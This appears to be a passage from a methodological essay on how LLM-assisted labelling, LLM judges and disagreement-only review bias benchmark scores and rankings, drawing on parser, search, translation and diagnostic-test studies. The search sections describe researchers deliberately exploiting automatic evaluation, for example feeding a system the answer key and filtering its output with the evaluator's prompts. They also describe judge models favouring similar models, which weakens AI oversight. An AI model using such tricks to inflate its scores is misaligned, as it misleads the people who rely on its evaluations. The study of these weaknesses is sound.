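The 2025 track compared only manual and automatic labels for citation support. It kept post-editing for another task, in which assessors revised lists of key facts that models had extracted from the documents. NIST's data page *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) provides relevance judgments with a code for how the assessor made each one. The code distinguishes manual, filtered and post-edited judgments, and for post-edited ones it also shows which grade the assessor saw. Researchers who notice the code can therefore exclude the assisted labels when they reuse the data.

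### Choosing a procedure by its agreement

In the Polish emotion-labelling study *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, agreement guided the choice of procedure. The LLM DeepSeek-V3 answered 24 yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it was ironic, sad or inspiring. The two annotators who corrected its answers had no definitions of the labels and were told to judge intuitively, so the model's answers could easily have influenced theirs.

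After a blind trial that lowered agreement slightly and took about 50% longer, the team kept the assisted procedure for the next 160 texts. Blind labelling made the annotators' judgements independent of the model's answers. Agreement doesn't measure that benefit, so the slight drop doesn't show that the blind labels were worse. If the model's answers had been leading annotators to the same labels, hiding those answers would have lowered agreement even as it made the labels better evidence about the model.

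The small decrease suggests that any such pull was weak, though a trial with two people can't establish this with much confidence. The study's final scores are also consistent with a weak pull. Positive specific agreement, which is calculated the same way as F1, was 0.79 between the two annotators, and 0.82 and 0.80 between the model and each annotator. Light copying would make agreement with the model slightly higher than agreement between the annotators, but so would a model that was slightly more accurate than either of them.

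The choice mattered because the team used DeepSeek-V3's labels to train smaller models, and the human check was its main evidence that those labels were sound. The researchers acknowledge that 200 texts may be too few to reveal systematic biases. A larger sample would not have solved the problem if the annotators still saw the model's answers. Labelling a quarter of the last 160 texts blind would have added roughly an eighth to the annotation time for those texts and given the team 40 more texts for comparing the model with people who hadn't seen its answers.

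## Which models gain, and what happens to rankings

When an annotator switches to a model's suggestion, the new label can also change the scores of other models evaluated on it. Another model gains a match if it gave the suggested answer, loses one if it gave the annotator's original answer, and keeps its score if it gave any other answer.

Suppose the suggesting model disagrees with unaided annotators on a share d of the items, and they switch to its answer on a share c of those. Its accuracy rises by c × d. Let s be the share of the switched items on which a second model also gave the suggested answer, and h the share on which it gave the annotators' original answer. The second model's accuracy then changes by

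c × d × (s − h)

If d is 20% and c is 50%, the suggesting model gains ten points. A second model gains three points if s is 60% and h is 30%, and loses three if those shares are reversed. Yes-or-no questions have no third answer, so a second model gains only if it gave the suggested answer on more than half of the switched items.

### Two parsers and three sets of labels

The parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues is the cleanest test of this because it scored two parsers on the same sentences, both against independent labels and against labels based on each parser's output. A dependency parser finds each word's head, which is the word it depends on, and the type of relation between them, such as subject or object. The usual score, labelled attachment, is the share of words for which the parser gets both right.

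The 360 sentences, about 7,000 words, came from essays by upper-intermediate learners of English. The annotators were five MIT students majoring or minoring in linguistics who had trained for two months and worked for five months on a similar collection. The team assigned their roles at random for each sentence, and reviewers did not know whether their starting point came from a person or a program. The team chose two parsers, Turbo and RBG, that did about equally well on standard tests but used different algorithms and produced substantially different output.

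| Starting point of the reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score | Turbo's error reduction | RBG's error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.29% | 82.05% | – | – |
| Turbo's output | 89.16% | 84.86% | 38.8% | 15.7% |
| RBG's output | 84.42% | 87.87% | 12.0% | 32.4% |

Turbo and RBG are practically tied when scored against the human-based labels. Turbo leads by 4.3 points on labels that annotators made by correcting Turbo's output, and RBG leads by 3.5 points on labels they made by correcting RBG's. A researcher with only one of the parser-based sets would have reported that the parser the annotators started from was clearly better.

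Each parser also did better on labels corrected from the other parser's output than on the human-based ones, so part of the gain is shared between parsers. Turbo gained 6.9 points on labels corrected from its own output and 2.1 on those corrected from RBG's, so about 31% of its gain was shared. RBG gained 5.8 and 2.8 points, so 48% of its gain was shared. The parsers took their part-of-speech tags from two separate taggers. Each tagger's apparent errors fell by 49% on labels based on its own output and by 24% on labels based on the other's, so about half of that gain was shared too.

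These shared gains are net of some losses. RBG lost a match whenever a reviewer approved a Turbo label in place of a human-based label that RBG had matched. Its score still rose overall because the two parsers, trained on the same labelled text, agreed with each other on 87.3% of words, while each agreed with the human-based labels on about 82%. GPT-4 and Llama likewise agreed more with each other than with the unassisted New York crowd, so GPT-4's suggestions would probably have raised Llama's score too, though none of the reported F1 scores tests this.

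### Labels that both parsers gave

Berzak's blind ranking helps explain the two kinds of gain. The judges clearly preferred the human-based label to a label given by only one parser, but were almost evenly split when both parsers had given the alternative label. About two-thirds of the approved labels that differed from the human-based ones had been given by both parsers (424 of 655 for heads, and 415 of 632 for relation types).

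The specific gain therefore came largely from labels that a fresh judge rated worse than the human ones. The shared gain came from labels that were about as good as the human ones, but it can still inflate scores. If the parsers are right in half of those cases, adopting their answers makes the reference no more accurate, yet both parsers now match it every time.

Based on this result, Berzak and colleagues propose a hybrid procedure in which people review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This would save time and should remove most of the specific gain, so it is a sensible way to produce training data. It is less suitable for a test set, because the shared gain would remain and every parser of the same general kind would still score higher than it does against independent labels.

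### Taking the suggestions from a different model

An obvious precaution is to leave the model that suggests the labels out of the test. In Berzak's experiment, switching to the other parser's output would have removed 69% of Turbo's error reduction and 52% of RBG's. For language models, the effect would depend on how often different models make the same mistakes, which several recent studies have measured.

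The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

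Pairs of models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The models accurate enough to suggest useful labels are therefore also the most likely to share errors with the model under test, even when the two are unrelated.

Some of this agreement has less worrying explanations. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would choose it more often than chance. And if the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error, which would happen most often with accurate models.

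*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses the first of these problems. It compares 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrects for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. It also measures how different each pair's writing is, using a compression program that shrinks two texts further when they share patterns. On a scale where zero means no more shared errors than expected, pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, and the fifth of pairs with the most different writing averaged 0.086. Picking a very different model would therefore roughly halve the excess shared errors. For our purposes, though, the correction removes too much, because a wrong answer that tends to attract almost every model benefits all of them once annotators accept it.

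The figure is even higher for forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The size of the difference is uncertain because the human range comes from earlier research and because an unexpected event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction.

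In labelling studies, the level of agreement between models varies. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models and people scored academic English, and the models agreed with each other more than with people in virtually all cases. But in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), the mean kappa between models was only 0.23, far below the agreement between human coders. On a task like that, one model's suggestions might barely raise another model's score, or might even lower it.

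None of these studies had people label anything with a model's help, so they suggest how large the shared gain could be but don't measure it. Using a different model is still worthwhile, and some projects rely on it. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method that generates questions and answers for evaluating reports, uses two model families, Claude and Llama, as a defence against circularity. The paper also notes that circularity can arise by accident, through a similar prompt or the same underlying model. The evidence suggests that using two families reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

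### When the labelling model is part of the system

If annotators accepted every suggestion, the model's suggestions would become the reference labels and it would get a perfect score. Search evaluation comes close to this when organisers use a model to grade passages and participants use the same model to rank them. Clarke and Dietz simulated this case with data from TREC 2024. They reordered each submitted system's results to put the passages that GPT-4o had graded highest at the top. They then scored the new rankings with the same GPT-4o grades, and separately with the human assessors' labels.

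Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under GPT-4o's grades, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Under the human labels the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The two sets of labels also agreed less about which systems were better:

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau, as submitted | Kendall's tau, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

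Among the top 60, the share of pairs in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, tau after re-ranking was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders under the two sets of labels.

Re-ranking with GPT-4o's grades also consistently raised the systems' scores under the human labels, so part of the improvement was real. The inflation is the part that appears only under GPT-4o's own labels. In a run that the two researchers' team had submitted to the real evaluation, re-ranking the organisers' baseline with an LLM's grades moved it from ninth to fourth place under the human labels, and from seventh to third under the automatic ones.

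Circularity probably doesn't explain all of the fall in tau. When every system uses the same re-ranker, their results are more alike, so any two sets of labels would be less likely to produce the same ranking. The figure for the top five is also based on just ten pairs of systems and 27 human-judged topics. The gap between 0.95 and about 0.70 is better evidence because it is large and appears in all twelve systems.

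The simulation gave the systems the same grades used to score them, which real participants wouldn't have. In its other, more realistic run, the team pooled the top passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them with a different published prompt, and then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs. The team designed this run to exploit the automatic evaluation, and it ranked fifth under GPT-4o's labels but 28th under the assessors'.

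Having people write the answer key does not prevent inflated scores if a system can predict what they wrote. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insider Knowledge* using Crucible, a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The evaluation checks each report for "nuggets", key facts that assessors had written as questions and answers without an LLM's help. When the researchers gave Crucible those nuggets, the share its reports covered rose by 44–59%. When Crucible also used the evaluation's prompts to discard sentences that would fail, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

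The researchers regard these scores as artefacts. When they compared two of the reports, they could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, although one of them found the citations in the filtered report more trustworthy. A new test at TREC 2025 supported their view. Filtering citations with the evaluation's prompt raised automatic citation scores from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored about the same. In another track, where people judged the citations, scores for different versions of the system ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

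In many evaluations, an LLM now proposes the nuggets and people filter them, which makes them assisted labels. No real participant would have the exact nuggets, but a system built on a similar LLM may produce many of them without anyone intending to cheat. Dietz and colleagues had to use a 2024 collection of 19 report requests because they could find no other public collection with nuggets written entirely by people.

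### Judges that favour related systems

Systems that are related to the labelling model but not identical to it fall between these extremes. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) used several versions of Google's Gemini to judge search results from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections. Two of the rankers are especially informative because they both asked an LLM which of two passages was more relevant. One used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other used FLAN-UL2, an older Google model. The following table, calculated from the published scores, shows the Gemini ranker's lead.

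| Judge | 2019 topics | 2020 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | +0.013 | −0.019 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.019 | +0.016 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.047 | +0.028 |

The Gemini ranker's lead was largest when the same model was the judge. On the 2020 topics, all three Gemini judges put it ahead of a ranker that human assessors had scored higher. The differences are small and each collection has only about 50 topics, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels gave the Gemini ranker a statistically significant lead in both years, while the human assessors' labels showed no significant difference in either.

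Balog and colleagues put more emphasis on comparing the rankers with an ideal ranking built from the human labels. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, every LLM-based ranker scored higher than this ideal ranking. On the 2019 topics, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 under human labels and 0.864 under Gemini's, while the ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747 and 0.947. Most of the rankers that benefited used older T5-family models, so the gain extended well beyond Gemini.

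This comparison is less convincing as evidence of favouritism. The ideal ranking is ideal only according to the human labels, so scoring it with those labels is circular too, and its score had to fall under any judge whose labels differed. Gemini's labels also raised the score of BM25, the keyword formula, from 0.506 to 0.712. The LLM rankers gained about as many points, but they started closer to the maximum and so closed more of the remaining gap. One plausible explanation, that Gemini grades passages higher when an LLM has rewritten them, turned out to be wrong, at least for these models.

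Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, separated specific from shared gains more clearly. They used eight programs that reorder search results, from three families, and had each one judge all eight. Every judge tended to rank itself first and members of its own family next. For example, each of the two RankLLaMA models ranked itself first and the other second.

The judges also favoured some of the other families over others. RankLLaMA, based on Meta's Llama 2, and monoT5, based on Google's T5, each rated the other second best. Both gave much lower scores to Rank1, which writes out reasoning before giving its answer, and sometimes rated it hardly better than BM25 alone. The human labels also put Rank1 behind the other two families, but well ahead of BM25. These labels may underrate Rank1 too, since assessors had never judged 12–29% of its top ten results, depending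 on the model and the year. The company that built a judge's underlying model is therefore a poor guide to which systems the judge will favour. In this case, how the programs worked seems to have mattered more.

The pattern also appears outside search. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to exam-style questions were correct. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model it graded, based on how often the two chose the same options beyond what their accuracy would explain. All nine judges gave higher scores to more similar models, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' actual accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's,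 but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model was right more often (51% versus 41%).

A judge that can see the evidence may do better. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models checked answers against source documents to find errors planted by the researchers. They caught errors in their own answers about as often as in other models' answers (the difference was half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7). This result is compatible with Goel's, because a judge that can look up the answer needs to rely less on knowledge it shares with the model it is judging. In assisted labelling, related models probably have the smallest advantage where the text states the answer and annotators can check it.

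### Close races and newer models

The order on a leaderboard changes when some systems are closer to the labelling model than others, especially among systems with similar scores. Rankings can still look stable even when labels have moved towards a model. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) found that LLM judgments led to unfair rankings of the best search systems and a very high rate of false positives in tests for significant differences between systems.

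Models that are better than the labelling model are at a disadvantage because, as Soboroff points out, no system can outperform its answer key. Kim and colleagues observed something similar when they replaced the HELM answer key with the best model from each of several companies. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

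LLM-assisted labels can raise a weaker model's score and lower a stronger one's. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the labels come from a model that is right on 85% of items. A weaker model is right on 75%, and both models are wrong on 10%. They agree on the 70% of items where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong, so the weaker model scores 80%, five points too high. A stronger model is right on 95% of items, and the labelling model is also wrong on the other 5%. They agree on 90% of items, so the stronger model scores five points too low. The measured gap between the weaker and stronger models is 10 points, half the true gap of 20. In general, on a two-answer task, a model with fewer than half as many errors as the labels will score too low, even if the labels share all of its errors.

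People who correct the labelling model's suggestions reduce this effect by fixing some of its mistakes. The mistakes they leave stay in the test set as newer models improve. A model that answers one of those items correctly then scores lower on it than a model that repeats the mistake.

In machine translation, references can favour an older system. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 passages that people had translated from English into Hindi by correcting an older translation program's output. It measured how far each system's output was from the corrected version using the translation edit rate, which is roughly the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, divided by the second text's length. The average was 0.43 for the older program and 0.52 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The corrected version was closer to the older program's output more than twice as often as it was closer to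 the newer model's.

The study had no translations that people wrote from scratch, so it can't show how much of this difference came from the corrections. The older program may have used wording that translators would have chosen anyway. Still, *StalePO* reports that standard automatic measures reversed the order of the systems' quality when they used the corrected translations as references.

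## When people check only the labels a model disputes

Reference labels can favour a model even when people label every item without seeing its output. This happens when a team compares the finished labels with the model's answers and re-examines only the items on which they differ. This is a quick way to find mistakes, and most of the labels it changes probably deserve changing. But the team rechecks wrong labels that count against the model and misses those that match the model's own errors.

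### One thousand items and 130 disputes

Suppose people and a model each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The people's labels are right on 950 questions and the model is right on 900. Both are wrong on 10, which leaves 40 where only the label is wrong and 90 where only the model is wrong. The model matches the labels on the 860 questions where both are right and the 10 where both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 87%, three points below its true accuracy of 90%.

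The team then sends the 130 disputed items to reviewers. The result depends on how the reviewers settle them:

| How the disputes are settled | Measured accuracy | Wrong labels remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 87.0% | 50 |
| Always correctly | 91.0% | 10 |
| Correctly, except for 18 wrongly settled in the model's favour | 92.8% | 28 |
| By tossing a coin | 93.5% | 75 |

Perfect reviewers raise the score by four points. Three of those points correct an underestimate, and the fourth comes from the 10 shared errors, which still count as correct answers. If the reviewers also accept the model's answer on 18 of the 90 disputed items where it is wrong, the labels are still better than the originals, but the score is now 2.8 points too high. Settling each dispute by coin toss gives the highest score of the three and leaves the labels worse than the originals. Reviewing only the disputes can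 never lower the score, because nobody rechecks the items where the model and the original labels agree.

Let A be the model's true accuracy and q the share of items on which the model and the original label are both wrong. If reviewers wrongly adopt the model's answer on a share w of the items and wrongly keep the original label on a share u, measured accuracy after the review is

A + q + w − u

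The score can therefore still be too low, but only if reviewers uphold wrong labels often enough to outweigh the other two terms.

The review also raises the score of the model used to select the items more than it raises a competitor's. A second model that is also right on 900 items, with errors unrelated to those of the labels or the first model, would score 86% against the original labels and 89.2% after a perfect review. The first model's lead would grow from 1 point to 1.8, although the two are equally accurate. All 10 remaining wrong labels match the first model's answers, while on average only one matches the second's.

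### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. As Lipman and Astles (1998) describe it in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, a laboratory runs a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, then settles any disagreement with a third test.

In the 1990s the procedure became controversial because of its use with DNA-based tests for chlamydia, a bacterial infection. The comparison test was cell culture, which could miss many infections, so a patient with a positive DNA test and a negative culture might well be infected. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes how researchers retested such specimens, reclassified patients as infected if the retest was positive, and recalculated the DNA test's sensitivity and specificity. Without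 some correction, infections that the DNA test found and culture missed would have counted as false positives.

Critics objected that researchers used the confirmatory test selectively. Hadgu (1996) questioned the practice in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, and Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996) discussed it in *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*, both in The Lancet. Retesting only patients who tested positive on the new test can add infections that the new test found, but never infections that both tests missed. Every reclassification therefore raises both the sensitivity and the specificity of the new test.

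Whether the corrected figures are better or worse than the uncorrected ones depends on the errors that the two tests share. An invented example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows that correction can make some figures better and others worse. Of the 220 people in the example, 51 have the condition. The new test and the comparison test disagree on nine people, and a perfect third test agrees with the new one in eight of those cases.

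| | Before resolving disputes | After resolving disputes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Overall agreement or accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Specificity ends up closer to the truth, but sensitivity, which was already too high, rises further. The new test made eight errors, and the comparison test made seven of the same ones, so the third test could expose only one. In six of those seven errors, both tests had missed a person who had the condition. The same thing happens in labelling when both the annotators and the model overlook a rare label. A review of disagreements would never find it, and the model's recall would look better than it is.

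The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison test. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disputed cases alone, even when the third test used to settle them is never wrong. It also points out that settling them by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement.

That now seems to be the usual view. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that experts typically don't recommend the procedure because its estimates are biased, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* uses it as an example of a practice that introduces bias. Laboratories still investigate disagreements, which is reasonable if they don't change the score. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers ran further tests on disputed specimens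 and reported the results, but did not recalculate the panel's performance.

The older habit persists, though. For *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers retested only the specimens on which two respiratory tests disagreed, then compared each test with the majority result of the three. When the first two tests agree, a third can't change the majority, so this rule didn't require retesting those specimens. But it also counts any error the first two tests share as correct.

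### Benchmarks repaired with the help of models

Researchers have revived the same procedure to clean up the tests used for language models. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 640 items from four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. The combined answers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 differed from the original labels on about 180 items. Two of the paper's authors, both experts, labelled these items without seeing the original labels or the models' answers, then discussed the cases on which they differed. The remaining 460 or so items kept their original labels without a check.

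The experts found 84 wrong labels, slightly fewer than half of those in dispute. With the corrected labels, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (helped to select the items) | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 (helped to select the items) | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 55% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 76% | 73% |

DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, had been trained on labels from the same datasets. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it learned the errors in those labels, which would explain why it scored lower once the experts corrected the test labels.

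Most of the ten-point gain for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 is probably real. The experts never saw the models' answers, so they could not have been following them, and they upheld the original label more often than not. GPT-4o gained nearly as much, though it had not helped select the items. The size of the remaining bias is unknown because nobody examined the undisputed labels. If 5% of them were wrong, about 23 shared errors would remain, and the combined models' score would be about 3.6 points too high.

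In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised fifteen older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model answered differently from the label. A bad label could therefore escape inspection only if every model gave the same wrong answer as the label. In describing the inspection, they don't say whether the inspectors saw the models' answers.

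They removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to 26, not counting one benchmark of questions about images. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, models made an average of 18.8 errors before the revision and 4.3 after it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2.

Removing a bad question has much the same effect as correcting its label. If the team in the invented example deleted the 40 disputed items with wrong labels, the model would score 870 out of 960, or 90.6%, even though it was right on only 89.6% of the remaining items.

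Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their count of bad questions is a lower bound, since all the models might read an ambiguous question the way its author did. This limitation does little harm to their main argument that leading models still failed at simple tasks, because people had verified each remaining error and an unchecked agreement can't create one. But an unchecked agreement can hide a failure, so the same benchmarks would be weaker evidence that a model had become perfectly reliable.

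A third project chose which questions to check without regard to how any model had answered them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) examined MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each subject to create a revised version called MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions they checked had one.

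Counting only sound questions raised GPT-4 Turbo's virology score from 60% to 93%. But in professional law, five of the ten models scored lower on the sound questions than on the original test. These drops were only two to five points on at most 100 questions, so they may be due to chance. Still, reviewing only the labels a model disputes could never have lowered that model's score.

In law and formal logic, some models also did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers. Some of the law results may instead arise because many of the questions are based on US law without this being stated, and a model that answers under US law can reach the expected answer. In either case, the model's answers match the key on faulty questions, so people checking only disagreements would have missed them.

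The two approaches can be compared on 100 high-school mathematics questions that appear in both MMLU-Redux and the platinum benchmarks. The revisions agree on 99, and Vendrow and colleagues attribute the exception to a mistake by one of MMLU-Redux's experts. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Vendrow and colleagues found just two bad questions among the 270 in their mathematics set, so there were few errors for either method to miss.

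### Screening annotators by their agreement with a model

A team can also use disagreement with a model to decide whose labels to trust. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) did this with *Auto-Features*, a collection of British car adverts. Annotators, mostly master's students, matched phrases in each advert to a list of features the car might have. Each time, they chose from about 16 options that an earlier LLM had helped select. Gemini 3.6 Flash then repeated the task on all 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its choices with each of the 44 annotator accounts' choices.

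The researchers had registered a rule in advance: an account was suspect only if its labels agreed poorly with both the LLM's and other annotators'. No account met both conditions, partly because few records had labels from two people. The researchers then removed two accounts based on the LLM comparison alone. One was a pilot session with six records and a kappa of 0.03, and the other had 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. They replaced all 30 records' labels with the LLM's. Kappa between the human labels and the LLM's rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement between annotators did not change.

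The removals look justified. The researchers reviewed every affected record and found that both accounts had habitually linked phrases to unrelated features, such as "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. The rise in kappa is about what we would expect if most of the 30 records, 0.6% of the total, went from disagreeing with the LLM to matching it. Labels taken from the LLM are bound to agree with it, so the rise is not further evidence that the labels improved.

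Stricter screening could do more damage. Suppose 40 equally careful annotators each label 30 items and agree with a model 70% of the time on average. Some will agree more often than others by chance. Dropping the ten with the lowest agreement raises the average on those items to about 73.5%, even though the remaining annotators are no better than those dropped. On a subjective task, this rule would also tend to remove people whose interpretations consistently differ from the model's labels and keep those who make the same errors as the model.

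The 30 replaced records matter much less to this corpus than the fact that the LLM produced about 65% of the labels in the main test sets. Ventirozos and colleagues recognise that scores on those sets partly measure agreement with the LLM, so they built a separate test from 210 adverts with human labels and excluded any advert with a replaced record. A smaller model trained on the LLM's labels had an F1 of 68.4% on LLM-labelled adverts and 55.2% on the human-labelled ones. The adverts differed too, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

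They then examined 60 of the 1,713 cases where the smaller model and the human labels disagreed, traced about a third to human mistakes, and concluded that the measured F1 understates the model's true quality. That is plausible, but they did not audit the 29,397 cases where the two agreed. If a third of all the disagreements were human errors, about 570 of them counted against the model. Plain accuracy would then overrate the model only if it and the annotators were both wrong in more than about 570 of the agreements, or 2%. The annotators' typical mistake was to leave out a link, and if the model missed the same link, the omission would have counted as a correct answer.

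### Checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to also review some of the labels the model agrees with. The FDA describes a design in which researchers apply the best available test to every disputed case and to a random sample of the undisputed ones, then adjust their estimates for the sampling.

In the example with 1,000 items, reviewers might check one in five of the 870 agreements. If they find two wrong labels among those 174 items, each stands for five, so the estimated number of shared errors is 10. Subtracting that one percentage point from the 91% measured after a perfect review gives the true accuracy of 90%. Correcting only the two labels would leave the other eight errors in place and give a score of 90.8%. With the sample, reviewers check 304 items instead of 130, which is still less than a third of the set.

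The estimate is based on only two errors, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points. The check can rule out a large bias but can't measure a small one accurately. Even if reviewers had found no errors in the sample, as many as 1.7% of the agreements could plausibly be wrong.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when they check agreements than when they check disputed items, because so few agreements are wrong. Reviewers who err on 2% of items would wrongly reject about 17 of the 860 correct agreements if they checked them all, more than the 10 real errors. Someone else should therefore confirm each apparent error before it enters the estimate.

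Disputed and undisputed items should go to reviewers in one shuffled list, with both the original labels and the model's answers hidden. If only the model's answers are hidden on a yes-or-no task, a reviewer who sees the original label and knows the item is disputed can work out the model's answer.

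## When the higher score may be the more accurate one

Crowd workers misread texts, overlook labels and lose interest, and a suggestion from an LLM can help them notice something they missed. If a model does a task better than the crowd, a score against the crowd's independent labels can understate its performance, and a score against assisted labels may be closer to the truth. Calling the rise in score inflation assumes that the independent labels were better than the assisted ones.

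### A model that outperformed the crowd

English speakers use "they" for several people, for one particular person and for an unspecified person, as in "any expert worth their salt". In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 LLM configurations tell these uses apart in 174 Reddit comments. The reference labels were Hartmann's own, and a colleague's labels agreed well with them (kappa of 0.83). The set excluded comments too ambiguous to settle.

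The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. Only one person did better than the model, with 95.7%.

The majority vote was wrong on 13.8% of comments and Kimi K3 on 5.5%, so using the majority vote as the reference would have understated the model's accuracy of 94.5%. Even if the majority had also made all of the model's errors, the two would have disagreed on about 8% of comments, and the model would have scored at most 92%. If they had no errors in common, it would have scored about 81%. Suggestions that led people to the right answers would have raised the model's score, and most of that increase would have brought the score closer to its true accuracy.

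### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make a broader case in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy or contains moral rhetoric. Thirteen LLMs, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, all PhD students in political science, used the same codebooks and did not see one another's labels.

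The crowd workers labelled 20 texts per study. On those texts, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.329 between an LLM and a researcher, and 0.199 between a crowd worker and a researcher. The LLMs agreed with the researchers more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence when people and a model disagree.

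The result suggests that scoring a good model against one crowd worker's labels would understate its accuracy. It is weaker evidence about a baseline that combines several workers' labels, because the comparison paired individual workers with individual researchers. If five workers are each right 75% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The crowd's majority vote might therefore have come much closer to the researchers' labels than the individual workers' labels did.

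The codebooks may also have favoured the models. The researchers wrote them with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 LLMs, and checked them against the original articles. To address concerns about quality, they repeated part of the work with detailed codebooks from three other projects. The more capable LLMs still agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the repeat did not include crowd workers.

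Five subject specialists labelled the texts from two of the studies. Half of these texts were ones on which the LLMs agreed with each other most, and half were ones on which they agreed least. The table shows how often pairs of labels matched:

| Texts | Two specialists | Specialist and LLM | Specialist and crowd worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs agreed most | 93% | 90% | 68% |
| LLMs agreed least | 60% | 56% | 66% |

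The LLMs were much closer to the specialists than the crowd workers were on the clear texts, but slightly further from them on the contested ones. Some of this reversal comes from how the texts were selected, because when models split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them must disagree with any answer, including a specialist's. The difference on the contested texts is also uncertain because there were only 20 of them. Even so, the models' advantage came from the clear texts, whereas suggestions seem to influence people most on ambiguous ones.

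No annotator in this experiment saw a suggestion. Accurate model labels make it more likely that suggestions would help, but that still depends on which suggestions annotators accept. If they catch the obvious errors and accept the plausible ones, the errors that remain in the labels will be a biased selection of the model's mistakes.

### Two studies that found little harm

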